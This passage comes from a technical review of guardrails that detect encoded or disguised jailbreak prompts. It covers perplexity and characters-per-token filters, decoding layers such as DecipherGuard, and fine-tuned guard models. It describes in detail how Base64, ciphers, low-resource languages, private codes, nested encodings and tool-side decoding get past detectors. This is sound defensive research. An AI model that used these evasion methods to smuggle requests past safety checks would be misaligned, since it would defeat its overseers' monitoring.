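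Most of the 67 attacks come from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. Its staff usually adapted a published idea instead of copying the prompt, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of widely shared prompts. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers chose a representative set of attacks and held some back.

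In this scheme, an encoding must be combined with a core strategy that carries the request. The testers apply at most one transform at a time, because chained transforms tend to produce prompts that the model can't parse. Encodings therefore add far less to the number of possible attacks than augmentations do. Using one transform or none gives 18 options, while 21 augmentations that can each be on or off give about two million combinations, before the testers rule out the invalid ones. The one-transform limit seems sensible for now, but it could leave a gap in testing if stronger models learn to read layered encodings.

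FAR.AI's scheme is probably more practical for someone building a guardrail. It separates the disguise from the argument that comes with it, so a tester can remove the disguise and see what difference it makes. The Italian scheme better describes real conversations, where people usually mix several techniques.

### Is Zulu an encoding? Is a metaphor?

Strictly speaking, Zulu isn't an encoding, because no table or fixed procedure recovers the original wording. Two translators putting the same Zulu sentence into English will probably produce different sentences. Giarrusso and colleagues still include low-resource languages, those with relatively little text available for training, as a separate case within linguistic encoding. FAR.AI lists translation among its transforms, alongside the encodings.

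They have a good reason, since a request in Zulu can get past a weak detector the same way a request in Base64 can. Using Zulu may also lower the quality of the answer, as Scots Gaelic did.

A company that blocked all the Base64 its detector couldn't read would annoy some programmers, but blocking Zulu for the same reason would shut out ordinary users who speak it, including more than ten million people for whom it is a first language. The company may therefore treat an unfamiliar encoding as a small warning sign, but it shouldn't treat an unfamiliar language as one. If its detector can't read a language, the only acceptable remedy is to add a check that understands what the person wrote.

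A metaphor is even further from an encoding. "The leaves are ready for their bath" might mean that it is time to brew the tea or that someone is about to wash a salad, and only the context can show which. Giarrusso and colleagues would count this as semantic rewriting, a family in which they include poetic rephrasing, but it isn't an encoding in the sense of a reversible change of form. A decoding layer has nothing to decode, because every word is already plain English. The detector has to interpret the sentence about as well as the model does.

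The same sentence can become a code, however, if the user told the model earlier what "leaves" and "bath" stand for. That earlier message is the key, and anyone who has read it can decode the sentence. Whether a phrase is a metaphor or a private code may therefore depend on something said ten messages before, which a detector that checks one message at a time will miss.

The last column of the table below follows from what each detector can read. A strong enough language model used as an input detector might handle several of the listed encodings by itself.

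| Kind | Can anyone reverse it without a key? | Trace | Best-placed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings | Yes | Few different symbols, unusual length | Input or output detector behind a decoding layer |
| Classical ciphers | Shifts and reversals, yes; scrambled alphabets, given enough text | Odd letter counts or letter order, instructions for the cipher | Input detector, with a decoding layer for famous ciphers; a probe if the model finds the key itself |
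| Disguised characters | Yes, with some guessing | Mixed alphabets, digits inside words, invisible characters | Input detector behind a cleaning step |
| Another language or script | Yes, for anyone who knows it, though the exact wording may be lost | The language itself, which is no sign of intent | Input or output detector trained in that language, or one that reads a translation |
| Pictures and other media | Yes, by looking or listening | An attachment, or long lines of symbols | Input detector that handles the medium or reads a transcript |
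| Private codes | No | The agreement in the conversation, or examples in a training file | Exchange classifier that sees the whole conversation; a probe if fine-tuning taught the code |
| Fragments | Yes, with all the pieces | Instructions for joining the pieces, messages that make little sense alone | Detector that reads the whole conversation, or an output detector |
| Coded wording in the answer | Only with the prompt | Slightly odd prose, or none | Exchange classifier, or a monitor on the model's reasoning |

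## Spotting encoded text by its statistics

Base64 and most ciphers produce text whose letters don't follow the patterns of ordinary writing, and a program can measure this difference without understanding the message. A detector based on this measurement is fast, takes little compute, and doesn't need to know which encoding the user chose. But it shows only that the text is unusual, and plenty of harmless text is unusual too.

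### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text token by token, and the detector records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is everything before it. If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

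In 2023, researchers began using perplexity to catch a different kind of attack. Zou and colleagues had published GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request so that the model won't refuse it. The strings looked like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated about 1,400 of these prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often short, and contained program code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

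A threshold on perplexity alone would therefore flag many innocent users. Alon and Kamfonas got much better results by also considering the prompt's length, since the attacks were long. Their combined detector caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text. They suggested trying the method on ciphers and Base64 but didn't do so.

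*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two versions of a perplexity filter. One scores the whole prompt, while the other splits it into ten-token windows and flags the prompt if any window scores too high. The second version is better suited to finding a short disguised passage in a long, ordinary message. Suppose a model gives each of the first 190 tokens of a prompt a probability of 1/20 and each of the last ten a probability of 1/1,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 24, only slightly above the 20 it would have without those ten tokens, but the last window has a perplexity of 1,000.

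The researchers set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. All of those requests therefore passed, which is reasonable for a filter meant only to catch gibberish. At most 1% of the GCG attacks got through on any of the five models tested. When the researchers made the attack program also optimize for low perplexity, its attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter. Only 20% got past the windowed filter, and by then they worked about as well as no attack at all.

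On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues thought dropping so many requests would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences.

Later attack programs produce strings that read more like English. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compares 1,012 attacks from five attack programs, including GCG, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexity. This matching was meant to make whole-prompt perplexity useless, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91.

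Their own detector keeps a running total instead of using fixed windows. At each token, it takes the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It then subtracts the typical entropy for the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and divides by the usual variation. It adds the result, Z_t, to the total, which can never fall below zero:

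W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t)

If five tokens give 0.2, −0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and the total can't fall below 0, it goes from 0.2 to 0, then to 1.0, 2.2 and 3.1. An alarm set at 3 would go off at the fifth token, even though no single value was unusual. The detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. It did better than the best windowed filter on four models, the same on one and worse on one. However, none of the attacks used an encoding.

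Perplexity doesn't separate encoded text well either, even though encoded text looks much stranger than a fluent attack. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, scored plain and encoded prompts with three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found no clear separation. One likely reason is that text can look bizarre to a person and still be easy to predict. For example, if a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits binary into groups of three digits, there are only eight possible groups. Once a model has picked up the pattern, the perplexity needn't be much above 8. By comparison, "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.6, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024).

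Measuring perplexity with a separate model requires an extra run for every prompt. The protected model computes the necessary probabilities anyway, so using them adds almost no computation, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. But a firm that rents a closed model may not have access to them. Perplexity can also be calculated from a lookup table of short word sequences, which *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes partly because perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

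### Characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog propose a much simpler measurement, the number of characters in a prompt divided by the number of tokens. The system has to split the prompt into tokens anyway, so the only extra work is counting and one division.

The method relies on byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a tokenizer's vocabulary. It starts with single bytes, which for English means single letters. It then counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. For example, if the training text contained only the words "tea", "ten" and "team", the pair "t" and "e" would occur three times, more than any other, so "te" would become a token. Then "te" and "a" would occur together twice, so "tea" would become one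 too.

A Caesar shift of three turns "tea" into "whd". This string never occurred in the training text, so the tokenizer splits it into "w", "h" and "d", and the average drops from three characters per token to one. The drop is usually smaller in practice because real vocabularies have well over 100,000 entries, including many short strings that ciphers produce.

*Broken-Token* uses a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as its example. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the English into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three, the passage still has 613 characters but splits into 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. For this tokenizer, the filter flags any text below 2.92 characters per token.

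Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar shift, leetspeak and reversal. This gave them about 120,000 texts. For each of four tokenizers, they found the threshold that best separated the plain prompts from all the disguised ones together.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
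|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The filter was least accurate at separating reversed text from plain text, at 99.1% to 99.7%. This may be because reversed English still contains many short strings common in ordinary English, such as "no", which is "on" reversed. The filter seemed to work on texts as short as about three tokens.

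The average can hide a disguised passage in the middle of a normal message, as it does with perplexity. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest moving a small window along the prompt and checking each stretch separately. They illustrate this with one mixed text and a five-token window but give no error rate. False alarms could be a serious problem, because a phone number or product code might be enough to push a window below the threshold. If one ordinary window in a thousand fell below it, a thousand-token prompt would produce about one false alarm on average.

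Other scripts need a second fix. A Chinese character often carries as much meaning as a whole English word, so even perfectly ordinary Chinese has few characters per token, and the filter confuses it with encoded text. The same happens with Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan deal with this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which comes from a model trained mainly on English. It has to break most Chinese characters into fragments of their bytes. Turning each fragment back into text on its own produces at least one character, usually a meaningless one, so the pieces add up to more characters than the original:

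ratio = (total characters when each token is decoded separately) / (characters in the prompt)

English and Base64 text both have exactly one byte per character in UTF-8. The greeting 你好吗 has at least two, because its three characters take six GPT-2 tokens and each token covers at least one byte. A ratio above one therefore shows that a prompt is in another script, so the system can avoid treating it as encoded English.

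This leaves some languages unprotected. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet, so its ratio should be close to 1, but a tokenizer trained on little Zulu may break its words into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan report no tests on such languages. They also leave out disguised Chinese and Arabic because they knew of little evidence that such attacks succeed.

### How far to trust the 99.8%

*Broken-Token* describes its accuracy as "near-perfect", which seems fair for these five encodings and these prompts. But the test set contained five encoded prompts for every plain one, so a filter that flagged everything would have been 83% accurate. A company would normally receive mostly plain prompts, so the false-positive rate matters much more than accuracy, and the paper doesn't state it.

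The accuracy for each encoding still gives a good idea of how often the filter flags plain prompts by mistake. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate at separating plain prompts from Base64, and just as accurate with Caesar shifts, leetspeak and binary. Every comparison used the same plain prompts, so nearly all the errors were probably plain prompts that the filter flagged. Plain prompts made up half the texts in each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

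A rate of 0.4% to 1.2% is 4 to 12 times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. Since attacks are rare, most of the prompts flagged at that rate would probably be harmless.

Zychlinski and Kainan also appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured the accuracy on the same prompts. This is usually a serious flaw, but they fitted only one number to 120,000 texts, so it can't have inflated the results by much. A bigger concern is that the seven datasets included questions about a video game, descriptions of science exhibits and ethical dilemmas, but none was a collection of source code or data files. A company whose customers regularly paste in error logs should expect a higher false-positive rate, perhaps much higher.

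The evaluation also included no attempts to evade the filter. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt perplexity filter looked almost perfect too, until they had the attack program take it into account. Characters per token is simple to calculate, so anyone with the tokenizer can check a prompt before sending it. The published accuracy therefore applies to people who use a standard encoding without considering this filter.

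Some disguises don't change the number of characters per token, so no threshold on that number can catch them. "The leaves are ready for their bath" has a normal number even when it is a private code, because every word is common English. The same is true of metaphors, requests split into plain English fragments, and answers that swap one ordinary word for another.

The filter is most reliable on well-known encodings, which are also the ones a strong detector such as Anthropic's is most likely to handle already. A company with a weaker detector would gain more from counting characters per token.

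### Unusual text and harmful text

The film example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* shows how little perplexity has to do with meaning:

| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---:|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the review's meaning but less than doubles its perplexity, while a typing error that leaves the meaning unchanged makes the perplexity more than seven times as high. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would flag the review with the typing error and pass both correctly spelled reviews.

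Harmful requests in plain English score low for the same reason, so Jain and colleagues could use a collection of them to set their thresholds. A statistical filter can catch a harmful request because of its disguise but will miss the same request typed plainly.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, lists harmless counterparts to several kinds of disguised attack. One user asks for a Base64 message to be decoded, and the result is "Hello World". Another asks why a space appears as "%20" in web addresses. A third asks where order A7B3D is, and the order number resembles a word with random characters inserted. These requests have much the same form as attacks, so a detector has to consider the meaning of the text.

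Several kinds of everyday material look encoded, or really are:

- Cryptographic keys often come in Base64. Decoding them gives random bytes and not a message.
- Software projects identify versions of their files with long hexadecimal strings, which programmers paste into questions.
- Spreadsheets and sensor readings consist mostly of digits. Many tokenizers put at most three digits in a token, so a column of numbers can easily fall below a threshold of 2.92 characters per token.
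- Source code varies. Common commands may be single tokens, but invented variable names and dense punctuation break into short pieces.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* raises the same problem for perplexity, warning that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and that one threshold and window size may not suit every subject. On emails to Gemini 1.5 models, its own filter caught 68% to 90% of the attacks from a program that produces gibberish and flagged at most 1% of harmless emails. But in tests on Gemini 2.0, the same kind of attack succeeded 97.8% of the time with a perplexity filter in place, so the detection rate is a poor guide to how well the filter protects a model.

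### Block, decode or escalate

Whether to block flagged text depends mainly on what the assistant is for. Blocking does almost no harm on a toll-road operator's assistant, because customers have little reason to send Base64 and can rephrase the question if they do. A programming assistant would be unusable if it blocked everything with few characters per token. A general chatbot is somewhere in between, but it has so many users that even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would annoy many people.

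Decoding is a better response when the encoding is standard. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches prompts for Base64, decodes it and passes the resulting plain text to a classifier. It doesn't block on the pattern alone, because legitimate prompts can contain similar structures. But a low count of characters per token doesn't show whether text is encoded or which encoding was used, so the system still has to determine both before it can decode anything.

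The remaining option is to send flagged text to a slower detector that can interpret it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with Llama Guard, Meta's language model for classifying harmful text. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt, so they used their entropy detector to select which prompts to send to it. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, this cut calls to Llama Guard by 17% to 42%, depending on its version and the threshold, with about the same overall detection quality.

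Every attack in that stream had an added suffix of the kind their detector looks for. Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that harmful requests without a suffix have about the same entropy as normal text. In this design, such a request would usually skip Llama Guard, leaving only the protected model's own training to stop it. A private code made of ordinary words would probably skip it too. A safer design runs a detector on every prompt and uses the statistics only to choose which prompts get a second, closer check. This saves less computing power, but it still checks text that looks ordinary.

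## Decoding text before it is checked

If a decoding layer runs first, a detector can judge what a disguised message means instead of how odd it looks. This works well for encodings the developers expected, but the layer can't decode ones they didn't think of, because they have to install each decoder in advance.

Suppose a prompt contains one encoded sentence. The prompt starts with a full-width "Ｐ", a wide version of the letter that appears in Chinese and Japanese text, and an invisible character splits the Base64 in two. The layer might process it like this:

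```
received           Ｐlease decode YnJldyB0[zero-width space]aGUgdGVh
normalized         Please decode YnJldyB0[zero-width space]aGUgdGVh
cleaned            Please decode YnJldyB0aGUgdGVh
candidate          YnJldyB0aGUgdGVh
decoded            brew the tea
verified           English
sent to detector   the original prompt, plus "brew the tea"
```

The system deletes the invisible character before searching for Base64. Otherwise it would find two short strings instead of one longer one, and short strings are easier to miss.

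### Cleaning the characters

Unicode often has several characters for what a reader would call the same letter. Normalization replaces these variants with a standard version. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four ways of doing this. Two of them merge only variants that should always look the same, such as "Ç" stored as one character and "Ç" stored as a C plus a cedilla. The other two also merge variants that look different, such as full-width letters and circled digits. NFKC, one of this second pair, suits a guardrail better because it undoes more disguises. It can also change the meaning:

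```
Ｂｒｅｗ      Brew
① cup       1 cup
2⁵          25
1¼ cups     11/4 cups
```

For this reason, the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. A recipe assistant that read the cleaned prompt could get the quantities wrong, which is another reason to clean only the detector's copy. Joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string, so a system that combines several messages should normalize the combined text.

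Normalization leaves plain ASCII text unchanged, so it has no effect on Base64, Caesar shifts or leetspeak. It also doesn't replace a Cyrillic "е" with a Latin one, because they are different letters that look alike. Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* warns that normalization can't remove every alternative way of writing a string.

Look-alike letters need a separate table. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes how to use one to compute a "skeleton" of a string. For left-to-right text, a program splits accented letters into their parts, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with the standard member of its look-alike group, and splits accented letters again. Two strings with the same skeleton look confusingly similar. For example, "brеw" with a Cyrillic "е" has the same skeleton as "brew"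 in Latin letters.

The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing names, such as web addresses, not for reading. The digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, so "11 cups" turns into "ll cups". A detector that reads whole sentences would probably do better with a version that replaces letters only in words that mix alphabets. This would still miss look-alikes written entirely in one alphabet, such as the all-Cyrillic version of "scope" that the Unicode Consortium points out. Flagging every word that has a look-alike written entirely in another alphabet would catch these, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary English and Russian.

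The look-alike table and NFKC don't always agree. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo says the table has about 6,565 characters. For the 31 characters on which the two disagree, the result can depend on which step a system runs first.

Deleting invisible characters can change what a text means. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width character in the middle and "names of" without it. Its standard lists the contexts in which such characters have a real use in names, and a guardrail could keep them in those contexts and delete them everywhere else.

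### Finding and checking a hidden message

To find Base64, a program can search for long runs of letters, digits and the few symbols that the format allows. A minimum length of 20 characters would exclude nearly all English words, but it would also miss "brew the tea", which takes only 16 characters in Base64. A lower minimum would catch it but would also flag many file names and web addresses.

Ciphered text has no such boundary, since it may consist of ordinary letters and spaces. The layer has to try its decoders on the whole prompt, or use a measure such as the number of characters per token to choose which passages to try.

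A simple validity test can reject many strings that decode as Base64 by accident. The string "cake", for example, decodes to three bytes, but the second can't follow the first in valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing text. Such tests quickly become more reliable as strings get longer. The chance that random bytes all fall in the ASCII range is one in eight for three bytes and about one in a billion for thirty.

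A Caesar shift always turns letters into letters, so the program needs a language detector to recognize the right answer. This is difficult for short texts, though rarely for full sentences. For example, "cold" shifted by three places becomes "frog", and those four letters alone don't show which word the writer meant.

The detector should get the original text as well as the decoded version, because a wrong guess about the encoding can turn a readable prompt into nonsense. Checking more versions increases false alarms, however. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of texts, checking ten versions of each prompt could wrongly flag up to 1% of prompts.

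### DecipherGuard's three decoders

Yang and colleagues built DecipherGuard by putting a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard, which they also retrained. The layer runs three decoders in order:

1. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If this works, it skips the other decoders.
2. Otherwise, it identifies the language. If the language is Zulu, it sends the prompt to Google's translation service and uses the English result.
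3. Otherwise, it tries all 26 Caesar shifts, including a shift of zero, and uses a language detector to pick the version most like English.

Yang and colleagues describe the last step as a ranking, but their printed algorithm stops at the first version that the language detector labels English. The two methods could give different results on a short prompt. The printed algorithm also has no output for a French prompt, unless the detector labels one of the shifted versions English. The detector can recognize 75 languages, but the layer translates only one of them.

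The researchers took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and disguised each in ten ways, producing 18,790 jailbreaks. Three of the disguises were Base64, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu. Five used fixed templates, such as role play, and two hid the request in program code. The undisguised prompts and 2,000 harmless instructions brought the test set to over 22,000 prompts. Llama Guard caught 81.64% of the undisguised harmful prompts but only 57.48% of the disguised ones.

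The retraining was light. It used a method called LoRA, which freezes the existing parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Here, the new parameters amounted to about 0.05% of the model, and training took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. The researchers then compared the components on 15,032 jailbreaks that they had kept for testing:

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
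|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With retraining | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

So decoding added 18.58 percentage points to Llama Guard alone but only 1.74 to the retrained version. The introduction of the paper gives different figures, 91.67% for retraining alone and 92.09% for both, which would make the second gain just 0.42 points. The higher figures are probably the right ones. Yang and colleagues also report an overall score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the false alarm rate:

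overall score = √(share caught × (1 − false alarm rate))

The full system scored 96.44%. With that score, its false alarm rate would be about 1.1% if it had caught 94.05% of the jailbreaks, but negative, which is impossible, if it had caught 92.09%. The last column of the table comes from the same formula.

### Why decoding added so little after retraining

Decoding could help with only three of the ten attack types, but it achieved nearly all of the possible improvement on those. Llama Guard alone caught an average of about 13% of these prompts. If decoding had raised this to 81.64%, the rate for plain harmful prompts, the overall detection rate would have risen by 20.5 points, compared with the actual rise of 18.58.

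After the classifier was retrained, decoding could improve detection much less, because the classifier missed only 7.69% of all the jailbreaks. Base64, Caesar and Zulu prompts made up 30% of the test, so even if every miss was one of these, the classifier caught at least 74% of those prompts without any decoding.

Llama Guard probably didn't learn to read Base64 and Caesar ciphers in under an hour. The training set had 940 jailbreaks, about 94 of each type, all labeled "unsafe". The easiest pattern to learn from 94 harmful Base64 prompts is that Base64 is harmful. This shortcut also works on the test set, which contains the same ten attack types.

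The training and test sets probably share harmful requests too. Each of the 1,879 requests appears in all ten disguises, and the researchers split the prompts at random within each attack type. If they used 5% of the prompts for training, about 40% of the requests would have at least one version in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained DecipherGuard specifically for the attacks in the study, and they leave other attacks to future work. Training on some encodings and testing on the others would have been more informative.

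The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the researchers didn't encode any of them. The test therefore couldn't expose a classifier that took the shortcut of flagging every Base64 prompt. Such a classifier would score very well but would wrongly flag harmless prompts at a software company, where they may contain Base64. Decoding should let the detector tell a harmless Base64 message from a harmful one, which may be its main advantage over retraining, but the test didn't measure this.

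Even so, the results are encouraging for a company that can't retrain its detector. Decoding alone raised the jailbreak detection rate by a third, with almost no effect on ordinary English prompts. Retraining caught far more jailbreaks but brought the false alarm rate to about 1%, roughly ten times the rate Anthropic aimed for in its early experiments.

The full system did best on Base64, catching 98.74% of the jailbreaks, compared with 2.55% for Llama Guard alone. The rate rose from 4.84% to 84.91% for Caesar ciphers and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu. This order makes sense because Base64 decoding is exact, while choosing a Caesar shift takes some guesswork and translation can change the wording.

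### Two more ways to recognize Base64

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector in which one language model writes and runs a short program that splits a prompt into pieces. Other language models check each piece, and if they flag any of them, the system normally flags the whole prompt.

Before splitting the text, the system checks for Base64, the only encoding it can decode. It treats the text as Base64 if it meets all three conditions:

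- The text is at least N characters long.
- The share of its characters that belong to the Base64 alphabet is at least δ.
- Decoding it succeeds.

The paper doesn't give a value for δ, which has to be high because every English letter is also a Base64 character. In "Why does vinegar fizz when it touches baking soda?", 41 of the 50 characters (82%) are Base64 characters. The minimum length, N, is also unclear. The appendix uses N for the length below which the system doesn't split a text, and sets it to 200 characters. If N has the same value in both places, the system ignores Base64 messages that encode fewer than about 150 characters, which would include many one-sentence requests.

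The descriptions also differ in what the system tests and what it keeps. In Shavit's main text, the system looks for passages that resemble Base64 and keeps both the original and the decoded version. In the appendix, it tests the input as a whole and passes only the decoded version to the later steps. The main text's design is safer because people often put Base64 inside an English sentence, and a whole-input test could easily miss it.

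The system flags a prompt if the decoded text contains certain keywords or is hard to read, even when the other checks find nothing wrong. This could catch a message that was disguised twice. It could also flag harmless data, such as a cryptographic key, depending on how strictly the system defines successful decoding.

With this procedure, GPT-5.2 caught 98% of the jailbreaks in a test of 400, up from about 60% when it read the prompts directly. But the attacks came from a method that searches for natural-looking wording, and Shavit reports no separate result for Base64, so the improvement may have come entirely from splitting the text and checking each piece.

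*Reflex-Guard* tests its Base64 decoder. The system converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses them to estimate how likely the prompt is to be harmful. On 100 harmful prompts in Base64, the classifier caught 7% without decoding and 100% with it. Decoding raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.25. This is stronger evidence for decoding than the DecipherGuard test, because the classifier was trained on ordinary conversations and instructions rather than a set of encoded attacks. But with only 100 prompts, the true detection rate could be as low as about 97%.

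The printed rule for finding Base64 can't have produced these results. It matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, and therefore any English word with at least four letters. It would match seven of the nine words in the vinegar question, and decoding one of them, "does", would produce the letter "v" followed by two bytes that aren't valid text. The actual program presumably has a stricter rule, but anyone who copied the printed one would damage almost every prompt.

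The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The precision and recall that *Reflex-Guard* reports for this classifier imply that it flags roughly 5% of harmless prompts. But the paper also gives 0.027 as the highest score of any harmless prompt in the test set, which would mean no false alarms. The researchers did not test harmless messages in Base64. The system labels decoded text with the word "DECODED", and the label itself might raise the score.

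### Unknown codes and nested layers

These designs cover few codes. DecipherGuard has decoders for two encodings and one language, and the other two systems decode only Base64. A developer could easily add decoders for hexadecimal, binary, Morse code and reversal, but no list can include a code that a user invents later.

Known encodings can also be nested. If a user shifts each letter of a sentence by three places and then converts the result to Base64, DecipherGuard decodes only the Base64, so Llama Guard receives text that is still in a Caesar cipher. A better system would run its decoders again on the output, up to a set number of rounds. With 30 decoders, there are 30 possibilities for one layer of encoding, 900 for two and 27,000 for three. Some combinations are redundant, since two Caesar shifts are equivalent to one, and Base64 is easy to recognize at any depth. But with nested ciphers,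 the program may not be able to tell whether it has removed the outer one correctly until it has also removed the inner one, because the text in between still isn't language.

The protected model has to undo the same layers of encoding, which usually makes its answers worse. Shavit sometimes blocks text that is still unreadable after decoding, but a company could reasonably decode two or three layers and send anything still unreadable for a closer check.

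Decoding time varies greatly. *Reflex-Guard* reports less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for its cleaning and decoding step. In DecipherGuard, Base64 decoding adds 0.2 milliseconds, while the Caesar step adds 37 because it may run the language detector on every shift. The complete layer raises the typical checking time by about 11%, from 333 to 370.7 milliseconds. Shavit found that the recursive system could take up to three times as long as the baseline, mostly because it splits the text and makes many calls to language models.

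The figure of 0.5 milliseconds that Yang and colleagues report for Zulu is probably misleading. It is a median over all the prompts, and only about 8% were in Zulu, so it mainly reflects the time needed to identify the language. Sending a prompt to Google and waiting for the translation would normally take much longer. Using Google also gives another company a copy of what the user wrote, which may be unacceptable in a hospital or a law firm.

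### Text that becomes readable after the check

A layer that decodes input before it reaches the model can inspect only that input. In August 2026, SecurityWeek and the Ars Technica article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported on an attack whose instructions became readable only inside the model's code tool, after the guardrail had checked the input.

Adding more decoders at the input wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a code tool can run any decoding program it is given. The system also needs to check what the tool returns before the model reads it. For this reason, Shavit treats tool output as untrusted text and runs it through the same detector as a user's prompt. Each extra check takes time, and an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task.

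A message is harder to check when the model decodes it without a tool, because there is no tool output for the system to inspect. The guardrail then has to rely on the model's answer, its reasoning or its internal activations.

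## Classifiers trained to read prompts and answers

A detector can sometimes catch encoded text without a decoding layer, as DecipherGuard's retrained classifier did. To do this, a detector must learn from its training examples either to read the encoded text or to recognize that it is encoded. Most current detectors of this kind are language models that developers have trained further to classify text as harmful or harmless.

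### From language model to detector

Developers start with a written policy describing what the detector should flag. They collect or generate prompts and answers, label each one according to the policy, and fine-tune a model on them until it reliably gives the right label.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) prints a typical template. It tells the model that it is a policy expert, lists 13 categories of unsafe content (copyright violations and fraud are two of them), inserts the user's message, and asks for one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to the correct word. A developer can also turn the two probabilities into a score:

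score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.12 and "safe" 0.84, the score is 0.125, which the company compares with its threshold. The model writes only one word, so nearly all the computation goes into reading the message.

A general model can follow such a template without fine-tuning, but it does worse than a fine-tuned one. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, in one version adding 32 worked examples to the instructions. A smaller model they had fine-tuned stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary users and cost less to run.

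### Small classifiers and guard models

Some detectors are tiny. Meta's first Prompt Guard, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, had 86 million parameters and was built to detect jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Its successor, PromptGuard 2, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), PromptGuard 2 targets only explicit jailbreaking techniques, so a company needs another detector to catch plainly worded requests for something dangerous.

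PromptGuard 2 also has a fix for prompts that disguise words by splitting them into unusual tokens or putting spaces between their letters, as in "b r e w", but a model this small probably can't decode much Base64.

Guard models are larger and judge the subject of a message. *Opir* (2026) recounts that Meta built Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on examples sorted into six categories, and that Aegis, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and others have since used much the same design. Their training sets can be fairly small. WildGuard's has 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-answer pairs, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Yang and colleagues point out that the original Llama Guard's training data included no jailbreaks, which helps explain why it missed nearly all their Base64 prompts.

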